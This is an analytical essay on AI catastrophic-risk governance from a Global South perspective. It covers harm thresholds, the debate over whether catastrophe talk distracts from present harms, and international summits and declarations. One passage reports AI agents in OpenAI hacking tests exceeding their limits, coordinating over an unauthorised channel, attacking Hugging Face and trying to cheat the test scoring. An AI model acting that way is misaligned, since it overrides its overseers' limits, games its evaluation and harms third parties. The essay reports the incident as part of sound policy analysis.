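The scale is based on recent violence in Africa. Attackers killed hundreds of civilians in the Ethiopian town of Axum in about 24 hours in 2020, and at least 3,000 people died in the five months after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election. Burundi's 2015 crisis killed between 700 and 1,000 people over a year, so an AI disaster with a similar death toll over the same period would probably not count as catastrophic.

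Malaria is Ireri and colleagues' best illustration of why local conditions matter. In 1955 WHO began a global eradication campaign that relied on spraying insecticide, with little local adaptation. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where health systems were too weak to treat existing cases while the money went to eradication. They argue that the parasite was the same hazard everywhere, but vulnerability and exposure differed.

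An AI harm that killed people steadily, as malaria does, would fail the taxonomy's test of suddenness. Ireri and colleagues accept this limit, and say that 1,000 deaths spread over a decade would be better understood as a social effect of AI, which needs other methods of study. Their list therefore omits surveillance, low pay for data workers and gradual job losses. These African researchers set out to correct a Western bias but kept the preference for sudden events, which suggests that it comes more from what safety tests can detect than from where the testers live.

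### A fixed sum or a share of the economy

Ireri and colleagues set their threshold as a share of GDP because the companies' threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars makes little sense in Africa. A loss of $200 billion would equal about 6 per cent of Britain's annual output, and Britain could borrow to cover much of it. The same loss would be more than 150 per cent of Kenya's annual output and about 20 times its foreign reserves.

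The American laws use a much lower sum, $1 billion, and are harder to compare. The table takes GDP figures for the first three countries from Ireri and colleagues and rounds US GDP to $30 trillion.

| Country | GDP | $1 billion as a share of GDP | 5% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | 122% | $41 million |
| Kenya | $130 billion | 0.8% | $6.5 billion |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | 0.03% | $180 billion |
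| United States | about $30 trillion | 0.003% | $1.5 trillion |

Suppose an AI system acting on its own attacks the port and power station of São Tomé, killing nobody but destroying $300 million of property, equivalent to more than a third of the country's annual output. The attack counts as a catastrophe under the 5 per cent rule, since the damage is several times the threshold, but not under the fixed rule, because the damage is below $1 billion.

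Suppose a similar attack in the United States destroys $1 trillion of property. That is a thousand times California's threshold but only about 3.3 per cent of American GDP, so it does not meet the 5 per cent rule. An attack that cost every country 2 per cent of its GDP would not meet it either, although the total loss would be more than $2 trillion.

The two rules set the same loss threshold for an economy of $20 billion, since 5 per cent of that is $1 billion. The threshold designed for Africa is lower than California's in smaller economies and higher in larger ones. Kenya's economy is well above $20 billion, so a $2 billion loss there would meet California's threshold but not the one designed for Africa. California also sets a lower threshold for deaths, at 50 people rather than hundreds or thousands.

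A rule that used whichever sum was lower would include all of these losses, but it would also require assessing many more incidents, some of them small by the standards of the companies involved. Ireri and colleagues intended their figure to help researchers decide what to test, not to serve as a legal trigger, and they expect to adjust it.

Any monetary threshold will also undercount harm to people who own very little. If a million subsistence farmers each lost a crop worth $300, the total would be $300 million, which is below California's threshold and well below 5 per cent of Kenya's GDP. Many of the farmers' families could go hungry. Counting deaths and injuries avoids part of this problem, because each person counts once wherever they live.

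### The case that poorer states should worry more

Several researchers from the Global South have argued that people there have more reason than others to fear very capable AI. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, made the fullest case. They meant systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They described six dangers:

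- Companies in wealthy countries could bring outsourced work home and automate it, and advanced robots could then do the same to manufacturing. Cheap labour is the main advantage of many Southern economies, so they would have little to replace it with.
- Armed groups could fight more destructive wars. They might never build such systems themselves, but foreign powers already supply drones to the warring sides in Sudan, and prices tend to fall.
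- Autocrats could watch everyone at low cost and use machines that will not refuse an order. Weak courts and underfunded civil society groups would struggle to stop them.
- AI could manipulate people more easily where they trust technology more and have had less schooling.
- Models trained mostly on Western data could push other cultures further to the margins.
- AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend could cause mass death, possibly even human extinction.

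The critics themselves raise much of what is on this list. It includes job losses, surveillance and foreign influence as present harms that more capable AI would make worse. A Kenyan government worried about automated surveillance would not have to choose between addressing current cameras and future AI agents, since a strong data protection law would help with both.

The argument is strongest for war and repression, where weak institutions clearly make the damage worse. It is weaker for manipulation, where Abungu and colleagues infer the danger partly from surveys of trust and research linking education to belief in misinformation, neither of which measured what AI can do. No state would be better protected than another against human extinction, so Southern states have the same reason to care about it as everyone else. Ireri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about loss of control.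 A model will exploit a badly specified goal in Lagos for the same reasons as in London, though African conditions may reveal the flaw sooner or make the result worse.

Abungu and colleagues also explain why these governments cannot simply protect themselves. People can reach a blocked AI service through a virtual private network, and the data centres that run it may be in another country. They therefore urge Southern states to appoint expert groups and form coalitions to influence AI while companies are still developing it. Their call for more attention to catastrophic risk shows, as did the Southern supporters of pandemic preparedness whom Butcher and colleagues interviewed, that the concern is not confined to wealthy countries. But these researchers are specialists, and others in their countries may have different priorities.

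### Where the danger comes from

Frontier AI differs most from health security in where the threat is supposed to come from. In health security, officials in wealthy countries look for danger in places like Ituri province, and the Congolese government does much of the work of stopping it. Frontier AI comes mainly from companies in the United States and China, so a resident of Kinshasa who fears a dangerous model depends on people in those countries to contain it.

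The IHR require poor states to pay for laboratories that also protect rich ones. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead place the duties to test and report on developers, and the fullest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York will also charge those companies for their supervision. If the rules prevent a disaster, people in the Global South will benefit without having paid to prevent it. The complaint that poorer states pay to protect richer ones is one of the best-supported parts of the case against health security, but it does not apply to these laws.

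The complaint about AI is instead that the Congolese government, which controls its own outbreak response, has no authority over a company in California. Abungu and colleagues think that mass deaths in the Global South would be especially unjust if they came from technology that mainly benefits wealthy countries. China is hard to classify as Northern or Southern. It sides with developing countries in the talks on sharing pathogens, but Abungu and colleagues do not count it as part of the Global South, and they expect China and the Global North to receive most of AI's benefits.

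The reversal is also incomplete, because a person anywhere could misuse a model that a company builds. Ireri and colleagues themselves warn that weak states and war zones offer more potential attackers and fewer ways to stop them. If an attacker used AI to make a pathogen and released it in such a place, the outbreak would fall under the IHR like any other, and the local health ministry would have to detect it. Wealthy governments that accept this analysis might reasonably ask poorer ones to police AI use within their own borders. Unless the wealthy governments helped pay for this, poorer states would again have to spend their own money protecting everyone else.

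## Whether attention to AI catastrophe crowds out other harms

Many critics claim that talk of AI catastrophe takes something away from the people working on surveillance and lost jobs. This is a stronger claim than that a legal definition leaves those problems out, which does not by itself take anything away from that work. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. In his view, AI companies avoid regulation by flooding public debate with future risks.

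The academic article *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies the charge to the Global South. It accuses wealthy parties in the North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". But it does not dismiss existential risk, and it also finds the usual focus on immediate harms inadequate for the Global South.

The claim is that catastrophic risks take up limited resources, such as newspaper coverage, researchers' time, grant money or the hours a legislature can give to AI, that would otherwise have gone to present harms. Neglect of present harms does not by itself prove this, just as a small malaria budget does not prove that outbreak funding took money from it. If a minister drops a data protection bill to prepare for a summit on superintelligence, attention to catastrophe has crowded out work on privacy, but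 not if nobody had planned a bill.

*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), a philosophy paper, calls this the Distraction Argument and treats it as one of three common arguments against the existential-risk view. It is an odd argument against that view, because a danger can be both distracting and real. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of an AI doomsday, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a reason to pay attention to catastrophe, but it doesn't settle what that attention is taken from.

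### Public attention

The best experiments on the question are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They surveyed 10,800 people online in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI escaping human control or threatening humanity. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

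Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

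| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
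| Impact (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few would probably look significant by luck. The adjusted P values allow for this, and researchers usually want one below 0.05.)

Six of the seven estimates are positive. The exception, the fall of 0.42 points in May, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and is the paper's best evidence for distraction. The June study did not replicate it. The June study's unadjusted P value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, which is consistent with a fall of 0.2 but not 0.42. However, half the May sample was British and the June sample included no Britons, so the June study could not have detected an effect confined to Britain.

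I would not generalize far from these results. People can rate two dangers as serious at once, but when a ministry spends money on one, it has less for the other. The experiments measured how a story affects its readers, compared with a control group that read nothing. They did not measure which stories editors leave out, and an editor who puts extinction on the front page may drop a story about a wrongful arrest. All the participants lived in two rich countries. Someone in Kampala who has heard little about AI might react quite differently, and it is hard to guess in which direction.

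*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly interprets the findings as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It discusses them alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

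People who campaign on AI risk have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public pressure, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a 2025 forum post, argues further that it is usually false to claim that one worry about AI distracts from another. This is plausible for the general public, who can worry about several things, but less plausible for a parliamentary committee with ten hours to spend on AI.

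### Laws and official bodies

Interest in AI's present harms mostly did not fall in the months after warnings of extinction became prominent in the spring of 2023, following OpenAI's release of GPT-4. People searched Google for algorithmic bias, and for the best-known researchers on it, about as often as before or more often. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. This is weak evidence that the warnings did not crowd out other harms, because interest in everything to do with AI was rising after the launch of ChatGPT, which could have hidden some displacement.

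The charge fits the international agenda better. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk dealt mainly with catastrophic dangers and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international processes and national laws were better suited to addressing the remaining harms.

A later British decision comes closer to a documented case of displacement. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers chose to focus its experts on the most severe dangers. But even this decision did not cleanly separate severe dangers from present harms, because ministers also gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse images.

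Other events of 2025 suggest that both kinds of harm were losing to economic growth:

- In January, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, including its provisions on dangerous capabilities and on discrimination. He wanted to remove what he saw as barriers to American leadership in AI.
- In October, two weeks after signing California's law on catastrophic risk, Governor Gavin Newsom signed another on chatbots that act as companions. He vetoed a bill to restrict employers' use of software in disciplining and dismissing workers, objecting that it was too broad and would burden businesses.
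- In November, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, possibly until December 2027. The rules for general-purpose models had applied since August.

The European delay looks most like crowding out, because the rules covering catastrophe went ahead while the rules covering discrimination waited, but the work on frontier models is unlikely to have caused it. The Commission attributed the delay to late technical standards, which separate standards bodies write. Companies had also pressed for relief.

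### Research

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) measured how much AI research goes to each kind of harm. They collected 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and used a language model to classify each by its title and abstract. They use "safety" as the AI companies do, for work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and "ethics" for work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

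The number of AI safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Silva and Oduro argue that safety has overtaken ethics as a field and pays little attention to people. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 37 per cent name no harm and only 11.3 per cent mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 per cent of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities.

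Their definition lowers the 11.3 per cent somewhat, because it does not count a reference to catastrophic risk as harm to people. An abstract about stopping an AI-made epidemic could fail to meet it. But the definition does not explain the 37 per cent, and the charge of neglect is still well supported.

The claim that catastrophe displaced other work does much worse, since there was so little work on catastrophe. Silva and Oduro count 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent of safety research:

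- 14 on scheming and deception by models
- 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities
- 2 on controlling models that might not be trustworthy
- 1 on biological risk

Another 72 per cent of safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Companies need much of this work to sell a reliable chatbot, whether or not they fear a disaster.

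Ethics research grew from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, or from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent of all papers. But at the seven general conferences, where most researchers publish, its share had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025, while safety's had reached 6.4 per cent.

A critic could fairly reply that 28 is too low. Many researchers study interpretability because they hope to catch a deceptive model before it does damage, even if they never mention this in their abstracts. The count also covers only ten conferences, leaving out the workshops, preprints and company reports where a lot of the work on biological weapons and loss of control appears. So fear of catastrophe may have drawn in far more researchers than the count suggests, and ethics research might have grown faster without that fear. To find out, someone would have to check whether the researchers who moved into safety had been working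 on discrimination or on something like image recognition.

Even that would not explain the neglect of the Global South. Silva and Oduro classify 42 of the 4,226 ethics papers, or 1 per cent, as mainly about Global South and decolonial perspectives. They put 58 under labour and data work and 27 under surveillance and policing. These counts miss some relevant work. For example, a paper on how badly a model handles Swahili would probably fall under quality of service. Still, the researchers who chose to study present harms gave very little of their effort to several of the harms that Southern critics raise most often, and concern about catastrophe can hardly be the reason.

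The classification is good enough for these broad comparisons. A second language model's classifications matched the first's in 98 per cent of cases on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, though agreement was lower on whether that concern was central to the paper.

Silva and Oduro argue that whether a harm is classed as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed. Their best evidence is a handful of papers which found that hate-speech filters and other safety measures harm speakers of African American English. The researchers presented this as an ethics problem, even though safety measures caused the harm. Silva and Oduro also report that most companies' safety frameworks set no threshold for discriminatory harm. NVIDIA's framework does cover "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's covers harm in ordinary use, so companies can include such harms if they want to.

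### Money

Crowding out should be easiest to see in budgets, but there are no reliable current totals to compare. AI companies do not publish what they spend on each kind of risk, and foundations label the same kind of grant differently, some as "AI safety" and others as "responsible AI".

The partial figures show no sign that funding for work on AI's present harms ran out. In 2023 the Ford and MacArthur foundations continued to make large grants to groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI systems. That November, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. In October 2025 a coalition of ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year fund with similar aims. These are pledges by American donors, and it is unclear how much of the money will reach organisations in cities such as Lagos or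 Dhaka.

The money for catastrophic risk comes largely from other donors, which makes a direct trade-off less likely. The best-known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also gives heavily to global health, including malaria prevention. If it stopped funding AI safety, some of the money might well go to bed nets rather than research on biased algorithms. A critic of Northern bias might welcome that, but people who call AI catastrophe a distraction usually have a different trade-off in mind.

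### What people in poorer countries say about AI

The charge also assumes that people in the Global South have other priorities for AI. Recent surveys support this only in part.

The Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, conducted between February and June 2026. In the median country, 37 per cent were more worried than excited about AI and 41 per cent felt both equally, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). People in richer countries worried more about AI widening economic inequality.

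Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to create jobs than to destroy them, and the margin of 27 per cent to 26 is effectively a tie. The Russian news agency APN (2026), which reported the country figures, also reports that in every country more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. In Brazil, 52 per cent were more worried than excited, the same as in the United States, which makes Brazil an exception to the pattern of middle-income countries being less worried.

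The previous year's Pew Research Center survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), gives a fuller picture of India and Africa. Interviewers questioned nationally representative samples face to face in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, so the results do not depend on who has a good internet connection. In India, 19 per cent were more worried than excited about AI, as were 24 per cent in Nigeria, 30 per cent in South Africa and 31 per cent in Kenya, compared with 50 per cent in the United States. But only 14 per cent of Indians and 12 per cent of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, compared with around half of Americans.

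Other polls found more optimism. In 34 of 37 countries that Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell 2026), notes high levels of worry in Western countries. In a survey of young people in ten countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, nearly 80 per cent expected AI to improve their education, its organisers wrote in the South African publication Stuff. Pew's results look more negative partly because it asked about jobs and inequality, and people can like a tool while expecting it to put others out of work.

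The British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and South Africa. Just over a third put AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026).

None of these figures shows that people chose between catastrophe and present harms, but they make one version of the crowding-out claim unlikely, because most Kenyans have not heard enough about AI for stories of extinction to have displaced their other worries about it. The figures also make it harder for anyone to speak for the Global South, since researchers who warn of surveillance and those who warn of catastrophe both seem more worried than the public in India or Nigeria. But so few people are well informed that low public concern is weak evidence about how serious either danger is.

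### What African governments put first

Governments matter more than public opinion here, because they decide which harms to regulate. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten African states and the African Union between 2023 and 2026. They also read AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the African Union. They rated how much weight each gave to development and to safety, which in their study includes privacy, bias and other present harms.

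All 13 national documents got the top rating for development. The ratings for safety varied:

| Weight given to safety | Countries |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments emphasize AI's opportunities and give safety comparatively little attention. In their own table, however, seven of the 13 countries rate medium or better on safety. The speeches fit the conclusion more closely. Ethiopia's strategy, for instance, rates medium to high on safety, but the country's public statements rate low. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed has said that "our slumber" worries him more than AI.

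When these governments do discuss risk, they mostly mean disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Kenya's strategy also names data colonialism and the power of large platforms, and Nigeria's has a formal framework for assessing risk. Iluobe and Selvan found little discussion of the concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology or the dangers of increasingly capable frontier models. So most of the limited attention these governments gave to risk went to the harms that concern about catastrophe is said to crowd out.

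Hopes of growth are more likely than fear of catastrophe to be crowding out safety in these documents. Nigeria ties AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to become the continent's AI hub. Iluobe and Selvan think it is an incomplete explanation that safety is a luxury for governments short of money for clinics and power stations, because disinformation and misused surveillance are already doing damage. They also suspect that technology companies help set the agenda. If so, Kayser-Bril may be right that the industry steers governments away from present harms, but in Africa it would be doing so more by encouraging optimism than fear.

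The study's sample is small, and translation problems kept some documents out. All the statements come from occasions when AI was the main subject and ministers were likely to be promoting it. Strategies are also a poor guide to what governments do. Both researchers want African states to take long-term risks more seriously, which may have led them to judge the material more strictly, though a critic of the catastrophic framing would probably also object to the neglect of dependence on foreign firms.

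### An outcome nobody has measured

The evidence supports the charge of neglect. Safety researchers seldom mention the people whom AI harms, ethics researchers seldom study the Global South, and several African governments have given little weight to either present or future dangers. The evidence also supports the narrower claim that attention to catastrophe has crowded out other harms at a few Northern institutions, most clearly Britain's institute. Little evidence so far supports the general claim that this attention has taken resources from work on present harms.

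Studies have yet to measure crowding out inside Global South governments, where critics say it occurs. A researcher could randomly assign officials in Nairobi, Abuja and New Delhi to read a briefing on either catastrophic risk or AI in general, then ask them to divide a fixed budget between data protection, labour standards, election security and tests of frontier models. The fixed budget would force them to choose between these priorities, which the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi collected did not. If officials who read about catastrophic risk gave less to data protection than the others did, that would be evidence for the critics' claim.

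Studying real decisions would be a better test, though a slower one. Researchers could compare a ministry's staff lists, spending and draft laws from before and after it joined international talks on frontier AI to see whether work on present harms shrank. The test would be stronger if they also looked at a similar ministry that stayed out. In a small ministry, the question might be whether the one lawyer who was drafting the data protection rules now spends her time preparing for summits.

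## Who shapes AI safety rules and who can use their protections

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, the first international agreement on the dangers of frontier AI, at the AI Safety Summit hosted by Britain. They promised to work together to understand and manage those dangers. The United States and China signed, as did 11 members of the Group of 77 (G77), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. But Britain chose the guests, and most of the world's governments had no say in the text.

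A minister in Kinshasa could agree that catastrophic AI risk deserves attention and still object that other governments write the rules. She might also doubt that the protections would work in the DRC, even if the rules were good.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Chile, India and Indonesia among the signatories, but China did not sign.

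Later that year a UN advisory body counted how many countries had joined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and the AI principles of the OECD and the G20. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had joined none, and most of those were in the Global South. Only G7 countries could have joined all seven, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so the number that joined none is better evidence of exclusion. It does not show how many of the 118 had wanted to join.

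In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at a UN dialogue that July had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). This can't be literally true, since UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. He probably meant talks like those at Bletchley and Seoul, and if so, most governments were new to them in 2026.

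By then more countries were already taking part in the summits. About 60 countries signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, though the United States and Britain refused. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in the series to be held in a developing country. One of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, while others covered subjects such as jobs, inclusion and access to computing power. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the closing declaration, almost three times as many as at Bletchley.

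Catastrophic risk stayed on the programme but took up less of the agenda as more countries joined the summit series. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises a New Delhi session on the widening gap between the speed of AI deployment and the state of safety measures. The session lasted one hour, at a summit that ran for most of a week. An Indian official might call this change a correction. Someone who expects frontier models to become very dangerous might reply that governments had lost their best forum for discussing that risk.

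### Geneva and the Norway–Finland call

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies that every member state could help to shape: a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador as co-chairs. UN News interviewed both ambassadors before it opened for *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), carried by Global Issues. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia said that developing countries feared falling so far behind that they might never catch up. Egriselda López of El Salvador pointed out that some countries still struggle with basic connectivity. In the same article, Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the scientific panel, warned that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

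BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, China, India and South Africa, had asked for this kind of forum. At a summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, its leaders issued a declaration calling for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and for attention to the needs of the Global South.

The subject became more urgent two weeks after the Geneva meeting, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability went beyond the company's limits and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had joined an unauthorised message channel and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that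 they could cheat.

On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland responded to such incidents with a joint appeal, which the Finnish president's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They made three requests:

- Companies should test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
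- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The call, which is not binding, also warns against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, so its drafters had clearly heard the Southern complaint. The table uses the World Bank's July 2025 income groups to sort the 20 countries whose leaders or foreign ministers signed at the launch.

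| Region | High income | Upper-middle income | Lower-middle income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Norway, Spain | Moldova | None |
| Middle East | Bahrain, United Arab Emirates | Türkiye | None |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Singapore | Kazakhstan | None |
| North America | Canada | None | None |
| Africa | None | South Africa | Kenya |

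Fifteen of the 20 signatories were high-income countries, and none was low-income. No country from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia signed. Five signatories, or 25 per cent, belonged to the G77 (Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates), compared with 39 per cent at Bletchley. Of these five, only Kenya and South Africa were below the high-income line.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 supporting countries the next day, and Perspektif counted 26 by 25 September. France had joined by then, but the United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland had not. By 20 November the total was 32 countries and the European Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Twelve countries had therefore joined since the launch, including France,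 which is a high-income country. Depending on the income levels of the other 11, between five and 16 of the 32 countries were below the high-income line, or at most half.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron gathered a smaller group on 9 November that included AI companies as well as governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the six countries that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All six are high-income and had also joined the Norway–Finland call. Ten companies signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

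The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The repository could help a regulator in Accra who can't afford to repeat the tests, if the companies put enough in it.

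The two governments' versions of the text differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that urgently need tangible results, but the Canadian version does not.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the declaration weak. Companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the signatories set no shared limits on risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. By 23 November, Macron was claiming the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

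### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN co-hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers had expected about 150 participants, in person and by video, but Xinhua reported in Chinese that more than 250 took part. They came from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. Military uses of AI were not on the agenda, though Guterres repeated his support there for a ban on autonomous weapons.

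Guterres's main proposal was a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, along with support so that every country could apply them. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted member states to develop it within a year. He also wanted companies and governments to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so that other countries could learn from them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had said beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or a regulation.

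Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to help pay for those systems. But he leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to contribute.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. Asked by an interviewer, she agreed that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She said the power to stop using a model has to be "a condition of the sale".

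The question about the bank was reasonable after the Hugging Face attack, but a kill switch would not always have saved the bank. If a Barbadian hospital bought an AI service that began to malfunction, the government could order it shut off. If an agent attacked the bank from a data centre in Virginia, it would keep running, because the order would cut off only users in Barbados. Making the company pay for the damage would cover both cases, but a Barbadian court could have trouble collecting from a company with no property on the island.

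Participants made one fairly concrete proposal about hardware. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Suppose that the 15 members of the Caribbean Community shared 1,000 of them:

1,000 ÷ 15 = about 67 GPUs each, or roughly eight servers of the usual size

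Eight servers could run most models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A team in Bridgetown could test such a model on Barbadian questions or adapt it for local schools. It could not train a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of GPUs or more, and it would need the developer's permission to examine a model whose weights are private.

The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She apparently meant the Norway–Finland call. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that a Finnish minister told the Finnish press the summit had heeded that call.

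The organisers never planned a negotiated outcome, which let them hold the summit quickly and avoid a fight over wording that might have driven some governments away. But the call to action does not commit any government to a sum of money or a date, and nobody can tell from it which governments accept Guterres's framework. Barbados has so far obtained only goodwill, which Indonesia refused to rely on for vaccines.

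### Incident teams and local tests

A country needs people who can act on a warning. If an AI agent breaks into a bank, someone has to notice, disconnect the affected computers, find out how the agent got in, warn other banks and get whoever runs the agent to stop it. Computer incident response teams do this work, and they usually know whom to call abroad.

Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 such teams and low-income countries have six. The ratio overstates the gap in national protection, because a rich country may have dozens of teams, probably including some that serve one company or university. The share of countries with any team is a better measure. There are about 25 low-income countries, so even if each of the six teams serves a different one, about three-quarters have no team.

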